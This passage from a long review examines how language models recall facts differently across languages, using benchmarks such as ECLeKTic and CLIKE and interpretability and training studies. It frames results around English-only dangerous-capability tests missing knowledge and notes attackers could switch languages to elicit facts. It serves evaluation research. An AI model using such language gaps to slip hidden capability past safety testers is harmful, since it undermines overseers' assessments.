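Both groups present human memory as an analogy and do not claim that models remember as people do. The comparison is weakest for autobiographical memory, the subject of the best-known bilingual experiments. Marian's students had learned Russian among family, at school and in a particular city, and an interview in Russian may have brought back memories of all of these together. A model has not had a childhood, though its training text describes many. The less famous experiments on biology lessons are more relevant.

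A second difference, which is harder to correct for, is that Marian and Fausey could choose the language people learned from, while developers of large models mostly use whatever text exists. An obscure Indonesian fact appears more often in Indonesian than in German. A model that recalls it better in Indonesian might be benefiting from a match between the language of the question and that of the source. But it might also have read the fact fifty times in Indonesian and only once in German, and so learned the German version badly. $M$ cancels out general proficiency but not this difference in exposure, because each language has more text about its own facts. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train a model on invented facts that appeared equally often in each language.

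The explanation may not matter much to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because a test in English misses the fact either way. It matters more for predicting whether the problem will go away. If the cause is too little English text, more English text about the same subjects should fix it. If models tie facts to the language they learn them in, adding text about other subjects would probably do little.

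Human results are also a poor guide to the size of the effect in models. Bilingual people can usually notice that they are stuck, switch to the other language in their heads and try again. Whether a model does this unprompted depends on the model and on how much thinking the tester allows. Marian's experiments also had no equivalent of a same-budget control, which would have meant giving the students the same prompts twice in English to see whether a second attempt brought up more of their Russian memories. Such a control is awkward to run with people because they remember the first attempt. Experiments with models can handle this better, since a model can answer the same question hundreds of times, each in a fresh conversation.

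The human studies are mostly useful as guidance for running those experiments. Marian found that the language of the conversation mattered as well as the language of the prompt. A tester who translates a question but leaves the instructions and worked examples in English may be changing only part of the context, and should try translating all of it. Schrauf and Rubin's results are a reason to record the language of the model's reasoning even when the answer is in English.

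In the Mandarin experiment, people's answers changed most when a question had several correct answers, as many practical tasks do. A model asked how to solve an engineering problem might suggest one method in English and another in Chinese, and perhaps only the second would work. A test with only single-answer questions would miss this. So far this is only a guess about models, but researchers could easily check it using harmless problems with several possible solutions.

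## Facts that models give in one language and not in another

The experiments on bilingual people involved a few dozen volunteers and very few questions with a single right answer. Researchers can ask models thousands of such questions in a dozen languages, and several groups have done so since 2025. They found that models often give a fact in one language but not in another. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the language and how much from models being unreliable in every language.

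### Facts with an article in only one language

ECLeKTic, a Google benchmark, contains facts that a model has probably read in only one of twelve languages. Goldman and colleagues sampled 100 articles in each language from a July 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Each article had at least 200 characters, at least 100 views that year, and no equivalent in the other eleven languages. Google's model Gemini then wrote a question and an answer from the opening sentences of each article. A typical question would be who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. The answer is Tobias Meister, whose article exists only in German.

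Native speakers then removed questions that gave away their own answers or were about science or other general knowledge, leaving 384. They also added context a foreign reader would need, such as a mention of the Israeli adaptation in a Hebrew question about *Survivor*. Translations into the other eleven languages, checked by a second group of annotators, bring the benchmark to 4,608 questions. The original questions are unevenly distributed across languages, with 64 in Hindi and only 16 in German.

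A fact with no German Wikipedia article may still appear in a German newspaper. If the model was trained on that newspaper, a correct answer in German doesn't show that knowledge transferred between languages. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) avoids this problem by removing all Persian-language exposure to certain entities from the training text, then measuring how much of what a model had learned about them in English it could give in Persian. The transfer score was 39.9%, compared with about 26% expected without transfer, so some knowledge transferred but most did not. This is cleaner evidence than a missing Wikipedia article, but it concerns the less worrying direction for safety testing, since a test in English would have found these facts.

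Goldman and colleagues score models in two ways. *Overall success* is the share of cases in which the model answers correctly both in the source language and in the language of the translated question. The *transfer score* counts only facts that the model got right in the source language:

$$\text{transfer score} = \frac{P(\text{correct in both languages})}{P(\text{correct in the source language})}.$$

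A model that could recall only three of the facts, but in every language, would have a transfer score of 100% and an overall success rate near zero.

| Model | Overall success (%) | Transfer score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7 | 40.3 |
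| Mistral Nemo | 7.1 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6 | 17.2 |

The paper covered eight of these models, and Google's post added Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025. Dividing the first score by the second gives the share of facts that a model knew in the source language, which is about 64% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. That model gave 42% of the facts in both the source language and another one, so it gave about 22% only in the source language. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives about 16%.

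Averages conceal large differences between pairs of languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro gave only 23.5% of the facts it knew in Portuguese when asked in Japanese, but all of those it knew in German when asked in Indonesian. Transfer was generally easier between languages that share a script. (The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, since it comes from at most 16 questions.)

To test whether the models failed because the facts were obscure, Goldman and colleagues built a second set of 964 questions from the most-viewed articles that lacked an equivalent in at least one of the twelve languages. The results were similar. Gemini 2.0 Pro had a transfer score of 67.8%, slightly higher than on the first set.

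Gemini 2.0 Flash was also tested with hints. Telling it to use what it knew in other languages hardly helped, raising overall success from 34.5% to 35.3%. Naming the source language raised it to 41.4%, and adding the title of the original article raised it to 47.4%. So the model could recall some of the missing facts when told where they came from.

As the first section described, the model answered almost every question when the article itself was in the prompt. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same with newer models in *Where's Waldo?*. They supplied two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language, and only the second contained the answer. The facts were too recent for the models to have learned them in training. GPT-5.5 and other closed models did about equally well whichever language the question was in, but three small open models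 did 12 to 18 percentage points worse when the question was in English. Leading models therefore have trouble mostly with recall, while small models also have some trouble reading across languages.

### Models that are unreliable in every language

The transfer score overstates the language problem. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, whether it is asked in German or English. When it is right in German, it still has only a 50% chance of being right in English, so its transfer score is 50%. Asking the question twice in German would show the same drop.

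Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, worked out the general case. Let $s$ be a question's pass rate, meaning the share of attempts that the model gets right. If the pass rate is the same in both languages, the transfer score is

$$\frac{E[s^2]}{E[s]},$$

where $E$ is the average over all questions. This equals 100% only if the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score is $\tfrac{1}{3} \div \tfrac{1}{2}$, or 67%. That is also what GPT-4o scored on ECLeKTic. It doesn't follow that GPT-4o was equally good in every language, because nobody reported its pass rates. But a transfer score of 67% is not enough to show that it wasn't.

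Bajpai and colleagues propose an alternative. They give a model ten attempts at each question in each language, plot the pass rate in the other languages against the pass rate in the source language, and fit a straight line through zero. The slope of the line is their Hardness Adjusted Transfer score, or HAT. A slope of 1 means that the model does as well in other languages as in the source language. (With only ten attempts, chance errors in the source pass rate would pull even a perfect model slightly below 1.)

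Bajpai and colleagues retested ECLeKTic on twenty models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The larger of OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models had a higher transfer score than the smaller one (61% compared with 53.5%) because it reliably recalled more facts in their source languages. Both had a HAT score of about 0.82. Across all twenty models, accuracy in other languages rose almost linearly with accuracy in the source language. Bajpai and colleagues conclude that larger models have improved at transfer more slowly than the older measures suggest, although newer models are clearly better at it than older ones.

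A HAT score of 0.82 means that if GPT-OSS always answers a question correctly in its source language, it would answer it correctly only about 82% of the time in another. That is a loss of 18%, compared with the 39% implied by the larger version's transfer score.

Safety testers should be careful about borrowing this measure. Because the line has to pass through zero, a question that the model always fails in the source language has no effect on the measure, even if the model answers it perfectly in another language. This is reasonable for ECLeKTic, where the source language is presumably the one in which the model answers best. In a safety test with English as the source language, the measure would ignore the facts that the English test had missed.

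### Facts about countries

Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) used much simpler questions in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*. They chose 13 languages, paired each with a country, and wrote about 800 questions that each had one of those countries as the answer, such as where Mumbai is or which country the artist Rashed Al Shashai comes from. They asked 14 open models every question in all 13 languages. Several models correctly placed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English or Swahili.

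All 14 models made fewer mistakes about a country when asked in that country's language. The best model, Llama-3-70B, was wrong 2.4% of the time in that language and 9.9% in other languages. For Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, the error rates were 10% and 46%.

Guessing could produce these apparently large effects. A model that has never heard of Al Shashai might guess Saudi Arabia because the question is in Arabic. A model that always guessed this way when unsure would make no errors about a country in that country's own language, however little it knew. Llama-3-70B failed on about a tenth of the questions in other languages, so such guesses could account for the whole difference. The previous section's formula for the advantage of matching languages wouldn't correct for this, since guessing helps whenever the languages match.

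If models guess from the language of the question, their wrong answers should also tend to name the country associated with that language. For example, they would often answer "Saudi Arabia" to an Arabic question about a Greek sculptor. This is easy to check, but Aggarwal and colleagues do not report it.

Some of the errors also come from misreading. Llama-3-70B placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but in Hindi it mistook the name for part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil. The model had the fact but failed to recognise the word. ECLeKTic is less open to the objection that models guess from the language of the question, because the language of a question about a dubbing actor reveals little about his name.

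### Letting the model choose a language

A model that struggles to recall a fact in the language of the question might recall it by thinking in another language. Diskind and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 3 235B and Grok 4.1 Fast. Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür had already found, in their work on language-specific knowledge, that models have some ability to choose a helpful language themselves.

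Besides ECLeKTic, Diskind and colleagues used a benchmark called CLIKE. CLIKE turns facts from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (such as France, capital, Paris), into fill-in-the-blank questions in 13 languages. Each fact appears in Wikipedia in every language in which CLIKE asks about it. The model has therefore had at least one chance to learn the fact in the language of the question, whereas with ECLeKTic it presumably has to transfer the fact from another language. They used about 2,000 of CLIKE's subjects, which gave about 18,000 questions.

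They always wrote the instructions in the language of the question. For example, a Japanese question came with a Japanese instruction to translate it into English, answer it, and translate the answer back. They also turned off Gemini 2.5 Flash's built-in thinking so all its reasoning would be visible. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
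| Answer directly | 54.6 | 38.4 |
| Think in the query language first | 62.1 | 44.6 |
| Go through English | 66.2 | 47.6 |
| Go through the source language, as named by the tester | – | 51.0 |
| Consider where the fact comes from, then choose a language | 70.4 | 53.1 |

Thinking in the query language raised scores by about 7 points on CLIKE and 6 on ECLeKTic compared with answering directly. Going through English raised them by 12 and 9 points, and letting the model choose a language based on the fact's origin raised them by 16 and 15. These figures seem to come from a single model, judging by the standard errors, but using other languages helped all six models on ECLeKTic.

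The CLIKE result is perhaps the more surprising, because working in a different language helped even though these facts all had some coverage in the language of the question. When models answered directly, their answers to the same question in two languages agreed only half the time.

These results give some support to both sides of the argument about English. On average, using English worked better than using the query language, as one would expect if performance in English is close to the best the model can do in any language. But letting the model choose the language beat English by 4 points on one benchmark and 5 or 6 on the other.

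The model did slightly better when it worked out where a fact came from than when the tester told it. Working out the origin may itself help the model recall related facts. If so, some of the 15-point gain on ECLeKTic comes from this extra step rather than from the change of language. On CLIKE, a model that chose a language freely, without first considering the fact's origin, did just as well.

In one example, Diskind and colleagues asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz earned his law degree. When the model had to go through English, it gave the obvious guess, the University of Buenos Aires. When it could choose the language, it identified the name as Hispanic, switched to Spanish and correctly answered the National University of La Plata.

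Another of their examples is less convincing. Asked in Japanese which company had built the Preconsa district, the model garbled the name as "Prikon" when translating it into English and found no answer. In Spanish, it answered that a company called PRECONSA had built the district. The English attempt failed at translation, before recall, and the question already contained the company's name.

### The same number of attempts in one language

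Translating a question, thinking about it and translating the answer back takes more text than answering directly, and the extra text gives a model more opportunity to find the answer. Thinking in the query language takes about as much text as thinking in a chosen one, so the difference between those two is a better estimate of what the language itself contributes. That difference is about 9 points on both benchmarks.

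Diskind and colleagues also compared methods that use many attempts. With 13 attempts in the query language and a majority vote, the model's average score across languages on CLIKE was 61.2%, no better than with one attempt. On ECLeKTic, 13 attempts in the query language averaged 50.6%, below the 53.1% from a single attempt in a language chosen by origin.

English is atypical, however. The next table compares 13 attempts in the query language with 13 in which the model chose a language each time. The first two rows show how often the model picked a correct final answer from its attempts, and the last two show how often at least one attempt was correct. All figures are percentages.

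| | CLIKE, asked in English | CLIKE, asked in Japanese | ECLeKTic, asked in English | ECLeKTic, asked in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Final answer, query language** | 70.0 | 53.3 | 53.9 | 45.6 |
| **Final answer, chosen languages** | 77.7 | 73.8 | 57.8 | 54.7 |
| **At least one correct, query language** | 84.0 | 68.5 | 75.0 | 63.8 |
| **At least one correct, chosen languages** | 86.8 | 85.3 | 83.9 | 78.4 |

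Letting the model change languages helps a great deal with questions asked in Japanese, but less with questions asked in English. For English questions, the gain is 8 points on CLIKE and 4 points on ECLeKTic, where each of the two scores being compared has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

The last two rows are more relevant to hidden capability, since they show whether the model could produce the answer at all. For facts with an article in only one language, the model gave 75% of the answers in 13 English attempts and 84% in 13 attempts in chosen languages. A tester who made all 13 attempts in English would therefore have missed about 9 facts in every hundred that changing languages would have revealed. For the more widely known facts in CLIKE, the figure is about 3. Some of the extra correct answers may be lucky guesses, since more varied answers are more likely to include the right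 one.

This is about as close as anyone has come to a same-budget control in English, but the model considered the origin of the fact in only one condition. A stricter test would have it consider the origin and still answer in English.

The choice of languages also matters. When Diskind and colleagues sent every English ECLeKTic question through a fixed list of languages, the final answers were correct 50.8% of the time, slightly less often than with repeated attempts in English. Translating a test into a dozen languages and taking the most common answer could therefore make a model look less capable than it is.

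The researchers also had the model switch from one language to another within a single response. In 99% of cases, it kept the answer it gave in the first language. Testers who want to know what a second language adds need to start a new attempt.

Choosing among answers was a problem throughout. On ECLeKTic as a whole, at least one of 13 attempts in chosen languages was right for 82% of questions, but the model picked a right answer for only 59%. A tester with an answer key can identify a right answer for the full 82%, but an attacker without one would be closer to 59% unless they could test the answers.

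### Better access behind lower scores

All of these results mix proficiency with knowledge access. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues), whose method is described in the second section, separates the two for about 80 models and 13 languages. Its general gap ($G$) compares the local language with English on questions that need no local knowledge, and its local gap ($L$) does the same on questions about local culture. The knowledge gap ($K$) is the local gap minus the general gap. Positive figures favour the local language.

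Subtracting percentages would be misleading here, because the two sets of questions are not equally hard. Someone who falls from 90% to 80% has doubled their errors, while someone who falls from 50% to 40% has made only a fifth more. Zhang, Fei and colleagues therefore use log-odds. If a model has probability $P$ of answering correctly, its odds are $P/(1-P)$, and they assume that

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b,$$

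where $\theta$ is the model's ability in that language on that kind of question, and $b$ is the difficulty of the question. Comparing the same question in two languages cancels $b$ and leaves only the difference in ability. On this scale, the fall from 90% to 80% is 0.81 and the fall from 50% to 40% is 0.41. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The study groups the languages by how much text is available in them, with level 4 having the most. The figures are averages over models.

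| Level | Languages | General gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| 2 | Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| 3 | Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

In the first row, the knowledge gap for Telugu and Nepali is $-0.27 - (-1.22) = +0.95$. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a general question in English, a gap of −1.22 lowers its chance to 23% in Telugu. For a question about local culture that also starts at 50% in English, a gap of −0.27 lowers it only to 43%. The model still does worse on the local question in Telugu than in English, but by much less than its poor Telugu would suggest.

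The general gap favoured English for every model in every language, even French and Chinese. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of model-language pairs. Languages with more text tended to have a smaller general gap, but the knowledge gap did not clearly vary with the amount of text. This may be why the local-language knowledge advantage is visible in Chinese and French but hidden in Telugu.

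Better models are more likely to do better on local questions when asked in the local language. Four frontier models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) showed this advantage, called a positive local gap, in most languages. Their weaker proficiency outside English no longer cancelled out the better access to local facts. In most of the model families compared by size, the local gap rose with size. If that continues, English-only tests of local knowledge will fall further short of tests in the local language as models improve.

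### Whether the result holds beyond local culture

The 98% figure may overstate the true effect. All 80 models answered the same questions, so any bias in the questions would show up in nearly every result.

The method assumes that translating a question doesn't change its difficulty. As the second section explained, any harm done by translation counts twice towards the knowledge gap. To account for a gap of 0.68, translation would have to make questions harder by 0.34, lowering a 50% chance of success to about 42%. For the gap of 0.95 in Telugu and Nepali, the chance would have to fall to about 38%. Those are large effects for translations that native speakers had approved. They rated at most 7% of the English versions as poor in any language, and the researchers discarded those and any rated only acceptable.

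Some evidence also suggests that translation isn't the whole explanation. A clumsy English translation should lower all models' scores about equally, but on Chinese questions, models from China had an average knowledge gap of 1.44, compared with 0.74 for other models. French models had a similar but smaller advantage in French.

The same pattern could also arise if models had seen the test questions before. Many of the cultural questions come from published benchmarks, so the original wording may well be in the training data, whereas the English versions were new. The general questions come from a well-known exam whose English original is widely available online. Familiarity with the originals would raise scores in the local language on cultural questions and in English on general ones, and both effects would widen the knowledge gap. Chinese developers may also have trained on more Chinese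 exam material than other developers did. Zhang, Fei and colleagues do not test whether familiarity explains the pattern, though newly written questions would settle this.

Every question was also multiple choice, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Calderon and colleagues found with reversed questions that a list of options helps models that would struggle to produce the answer themselves, so the gap could be larger for open questions. But reasoning helps models recover facts that they can't recall immediately, so allowing it might close some of the gap. Only 73 of the cultural questions are Japanese and 75 Polish, so the results for one model in either language are rough.

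The biggest limitation of these studies for dangerous-capability tests is their subject matter. The annotators of ECLeKTic removed science questions. Aggarwal and colleagues asked about countries and warn that their findings may not extend to other subjects. Zhang, Fei and colleagues looked for better access to facts only in questions about local culture. On their general questions, taken from a broad academic exam, models always did better in English.

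If models recall obscure technical facts the way they recall local ones, they would often recall a detail from a Russian-only manual more easily in Russian. These studies don't establish how many such details exist, or whether any would matter to somebody trying to build a weapon. Researchers could safely test whether technical facts follow this pattern by applying ECLeKTic's method to facts from harmless documents, such as the torque settings in an old Soviet tractor manual.

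## What inside a model ties recall to language

A model's answers can show that it gives a fact in Indonesian and not in German, but they don't show where its processing of the German question failed. Researchers can look for the failure inside open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some have traced single facts through a model's processing. Others have trained small models from scratch to see whether a fact learned in one language becomes available in another. Nearly all of these studies used models far smaller than the leading ones.

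### The steps between question and answer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer updates a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for every token of the text. The last token's vector in the final layer determines what the model writes next. A technique called the logit lens converts a vector from an earlier layer directly into a word, which shows roughly what the model would have written if it had stopped there.

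Suppose somebody asks a model in Chinese for the capital of Canada. Recall then takes three steps:

1. The model recognises the subject. Its early layers combine the tokens that make up the Chinese name for Canada and add information that it associates with the country.
2. The model retrieves the answer. The last token's vector picks up what the question asks for, a capital city, and later layers use this to draw the answer from what the model has gathered about Canada.
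3. The model converts the answer into the output language, in this case Chinese.

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) use this question in *Lost in Multilinguality* to show how recall can fail in LLaMA 2, an older model trained mostly on English. The logit lens showed "Ottawa", in English, in the middle layers, but the model answered with the Chinese word for Toronto. It had completed the first two steps and failed at the third.

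Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, tested which steps of recall depend on language. They took the last token's vector from an English sentence and inserted it at the same position in a sentence in another language. For example, they might take it from "France's capital is" and insert it into a Spanish sentence about the capital of Germany. When they did this at certain layers, the model named Germany's capital in English. The inserted vector evidently carried both the request for a capital and the choice of English, and it worked on a subject given in Spanish. Fierro and colleagues conclude that building a representation of the subject is largely independent of language, while extracting the answer is not. In the two models with the same basic design as today's chatbots, the request reached the last token before the choice of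 language did.

They studied only facts the models had answered correctly, so their results describe successful recall. Facts a model can give in several languages are also likely to be well known.

### How much the languages share

Schut and colleagues concluded that models make key decisions in a form closest to English (see the second section), and they measured how often this happens. They had four open models write sentences and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared before the word itself. In Mandarin, which shares no spellings with English, it did so for 71% of words in Gemma 2 and 41% in Aya 23, a model built for many languages. The English equivalent usually appeared first for nouns and verbs, but often not for small grammatical words. When Llama 3.1 wrote in French about a boat on a lake, "water" and "lake" appeared before "eau" and "lac",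 but no English equivalent appeared before "du".

The logit lens only shows what a vector resembles, so Schut and colleagues also intervened by adding vectors that push a model towards a topic, such as animals. Vectors derived from English text worked better than vectors derived from text in the language the model was writing. They also blended the vector for "the capital of Canada" with its Dutch equivalent. The blend produced the right answer about as often as the originals, and only the output language changed.

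The shared form does not have to be close to English. English made up about 90% of LLaMA 2's training text, and Wang and colleagues found mostly English words in its middle layers even when the question was in Chinese. BLOOM, whose training text was only 31% English, showed a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other European languages.

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (October 2026) challenged the idea that representations in the middle layers don't depend on language. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the token vectors in each sentence. If a layer's vectors didn't depend on language, the three versions of a sentence should lie about equally far from the average Spanish sentence. But in the first, middle and last layers, 98–99% of sentences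 lay closest to the average for their own language, though the separation was slightly weaker in the middle. In a further experiment with over 200 languages, the language was also easy to identify in every layer.

Martins and Dunn tested only Llama 3.2 1B, which is tiny by current standards, and Anthropic has found that larger models share more features across languages. Martins and Dunn's result is also compatible with facts being shared across languages. A vector of 2,048 numbers can encode both that a question is in Spanish and that it is about Ottawa, and the blending experiment suggests that a model can represent the two separately. The result still shows that the language of a question is available at every step, so it could affect retrieval as well as the final wording.

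### Where recall breaks down

A model that doesn't recognise the subject of a question can hardly retrieve a fact about it. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) tested recognition by having 12 models translate names between 17 languages. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the answer in either direction, it answered correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time.

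Larger multilingual models rarely had this problem. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 could translate at least one of the two names for over 99% of facts, yet it gave only 64% of them correctly in both languages. Most of its failures presumably had another cause, which in some cases was simply that it didn't know the fact. (The test was lenient, though, since a model may be able to translate "Ottawa" without recognising the Chinese for "Canada" in a question.)

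Liu and colleagues also added the English name in brackets after the subject of a question. This raised the same Gemma model's average accuracy from 73% to 76%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 56% in the largest OLMo 2 model they tested, which was trained mainly on English. The gains were largest for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

Other failures happen at the last step. Wang and colleagues examined questions that LLaMA 2 or BLOOM answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. The right answer usually ranked near the top in the middle layers, just as it did when the model succeeded, but a wrong answer overtook it in the final layers. They built a shortcut around those final layers, using 25 correctly answered examples for each type of fact in each language. The shortcut raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM.

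In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that most failures happened before the model converted its answer from English. They tested Llama 3.2 3B on 2,862 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model answered only 21.3% of the questions correctly. In 78.3% of the errors, the right answer never formed in English. In the other 21.7%, it formed but the model failed to convert it.

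The two studies disagree partly because they chose different questions. Wang and colleagues looked only at facts that the model could give in English. Lu and colleagues included all errors, so in some cases the answer may never have formed because the model had never learned the fact.

Lu and colleagues designed two interventions to find out how many of these failures were recoverable. The first was for answers that the model formed in English but failed to convert to the target language. The model could translate the answer words correctly 56% of the time when explicitly told to, so the researchers computed the average difference between its internal state when translating and when recalling facts. Adding this difference at layer 21 raised the share of English answers that the model converted correctly from 40% to 68%. The second intervention, for answers that never formed, added the model's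 average internal state after seeing five example questions with answers. Together, the two raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and by almost 38 points in the language that had started lowest.

So the model had stored many facts that it failed to give. But 19 points would be a poor estimate of how much knowledge tests of a chatbot miss. Lu and colleagues gave a small model bare sentences to complete, and putting five example questions in the prompt worked better than their interventions. The model may have failed partly because the bare sentences didn't make clear what sort of answer was wanted. A competent tester would already include examples or clear instructions.

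Some apparent recall failures are correct answers in the wrong language. *PolyFact* (2026) reports that for languages written in the Latin alphabet, OLMo 2 often answered correctly in English when it should have used the language of the question. A human reader would have understood the English answer, but an automatic grader looking for the word in the question's language would have marked it wrong. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made these English answers less common.

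### Facts stored more than once

A model could give the same answer in two languages because it stores the fact once in a shared form, or because it stores the fact separately in each language. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by altering a model's parameters so that it gave a false answer in one language, then asking the same question in another. If the model stores the fact once, the false answer should appear in both languages.

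Edits to a fact in one language mostly did not carry over to other languages. For pairs of languages with different scripts, such as Russian and Hindi, when BLOOM recalled a fact in one language, it also recalled it in the other 36% of the time, but an edit carried over only 8.4% of the time. Edits carried over best between languages that share a script. The models were all older ones with 7 billion parameters.

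Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B (*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, November 2026). On one set of facts, edits made in English with the most effective of three methods led the model to favour the new answer in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but only 54–59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that editing is an imperfect guide to storage, because the place where a method writes a new fact isn't necessarily where the model keeps the old one.

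Training a model from scratch gives clearer evidence, because the researchers then know exactly what it has read. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They mixed each fact into the training text 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages, and afterwards tested the model with multiple-choice questions. For a fact that appears $N_A$ times in language A and $N_B$ times in language B, they estimated

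$$\text{accuracy in A} = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B.$$

The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ measures how much reading the fact in B helps the model answer in A, relative to reading it in A. A ratio of 50% would mean that two Arabic documents about Cultramive help with an English question as much as one English document does.

For English and Arabic, the ratio averaged 0.9% across the two directions in a model with 360 million parameters, so it would take about 110 documents in one language to match one in the other. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the ratio was 5.9%, or about 17 documents. For English and Russian, the ratio was 1.9% in the smaller model.

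Arabic and English differ in grammar, vocabulary and script, any of which could stop facts learned in one from being recalled in the other. To isolate the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that every token had a different identification number in each copy. Almost nothing the model learned in one copy carried over to the other, even with 7 billion parameters. Separate tokens are therefore enough to prevent nearly all transfer of facts, even when the language is the same.

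Spelling Arabic in Latin letters did not help, because the tokens still didn't mean the same as the English ones. Replacing each Arabic word with its English dictionary equivalent, while keeping Arabic grammar and word order, raised the ratio from 0.9% to 12.6%, and doing the same with Russian raised it from 1.9% to 23.3%. Most of the barrier remained, perhaps because of flaws in the dictionary or other differences between the languages.

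This experiment comes close to settling whether an Indonesian fact is hard to recall in German because it appeared less often in German training text or because the model tied it to Indonesian. Gaber and colleagues controlled exposure, and the facts were still tied to the language. Exposure does matter, though. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that facts appearing more often in a language are more likely to be recalled in it, with near-perfect accuracy in Russian for facts that appear over a thousand times.

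Leading models can't be this compartmentalised, or they would do far worse on ECLeKTic. They are much larger, and their training text includes translations and documents that mix languages. Researchers also found some transfer in the experiment where they removed Persian mentions of certain subjects, having added Persian to a model that already knew English. However, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* describes the signs as very limited under its strictest conditions.

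A model can store facts separately by language and still have shared middle layers, since it has had far more chances to link the different names for Ottawa than the different names for an obscure company.

### The script barrier

In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) looked for the same barrier in larger models that think before they answer. They tested GLM-4.5-Air, GPT-OSS-120B, Olmo 3.1 and two versions of Qwen3 on ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo. They estimated how much the chance of a correct answer changed with factors including the model, the source language, and how well the model understands written text in the query language. They also recorded whether the source and query languages were the same, belonged to the same family or shared a script.

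Asking a question in the same script as its source language raised the chance of a correct answer by 12.1 points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Once script was accounted for, asking in the source language or a related one made no significant difference. A question about a Serbian monastery should therefore be harder in English than in a language that, like Serbian, is written in Cyrillic, even if the model is better at English.

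The 12-point figure depends on the statistical adjustment. In the three models for which Bandarkar and colleagues give a breakdown, the raw difference on ECLeKTic was 6 to 7 points. For example, Qwen3-235B answered 32.8% of questions correctly when the scripts matched and 26.0% when they didn't.

Names seem to be part of why recall depends on language. Bandarkar and colleagues started the model's thinking with a sentence that gave the question's key name in its source language, such as a monastery's name in Cyrillic. Accuracy was higher than with the same opening without the name, by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points when they matched. That closes only about a quarter of the raw gap. They also trained two models on a few hundred examples of thinking carefully about what a translated name might originally have been. The gains were small, with Qwen3-30B going from 18.1% to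 18.9% on ECLeKTic, although questions that crossed scripts benefited more.

Some of the barrier may come from the test. Names from one part of the world often have no agreed spelling in another script, so translating a question can make it unclear which monastery it is about. Bandarkar and colleagues argue that this can't explain the benefit of supplying the original name, since they compared the same questions with and without it. But the original name would also help a model given an ambiguous translation, so the experiment can't show whether the model is bad at linking names or the translation made the name unclear.

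All five models almost always thought in English, whatever the language of the question, though GLM and Qwen3 sometimes thought in Chinese when asked in Chinese. Thinking did not remove the barrier. Even when a model thinks about both in English, a Russian question differs from an English one because it contains the name as it appeared in the Russian text that the model read.

Script can't be the only thing that ties recall to language. The model that gave the date of the Javanese inscription in Indonesian could not give as much detail in German, although both languages use the Latin alphabet. Zhang, Fei and colleagues found that French, Dutch and Polish gave better access to local knowledge than English did. Their models had to answer without thinking first, while Bandarkar and colleagues tested models that think. Thinking may be enough to let a model recall facts across Latin-alphabet languages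 but not across scripts. Nobody has tested this directly, though it would only require running the same questions with thinking turned on and off.

### What an English test would miss

If models mostly fail when they convert an answer into the output language, a test in English misses very little of what they can recall. The representations in a model's middle layers are already close to English, so English answers need the least conversion, and translating the test would only lower the model's score. An English test would also miss very little if questions in other languages trigger retrieval less strongly than English ones.

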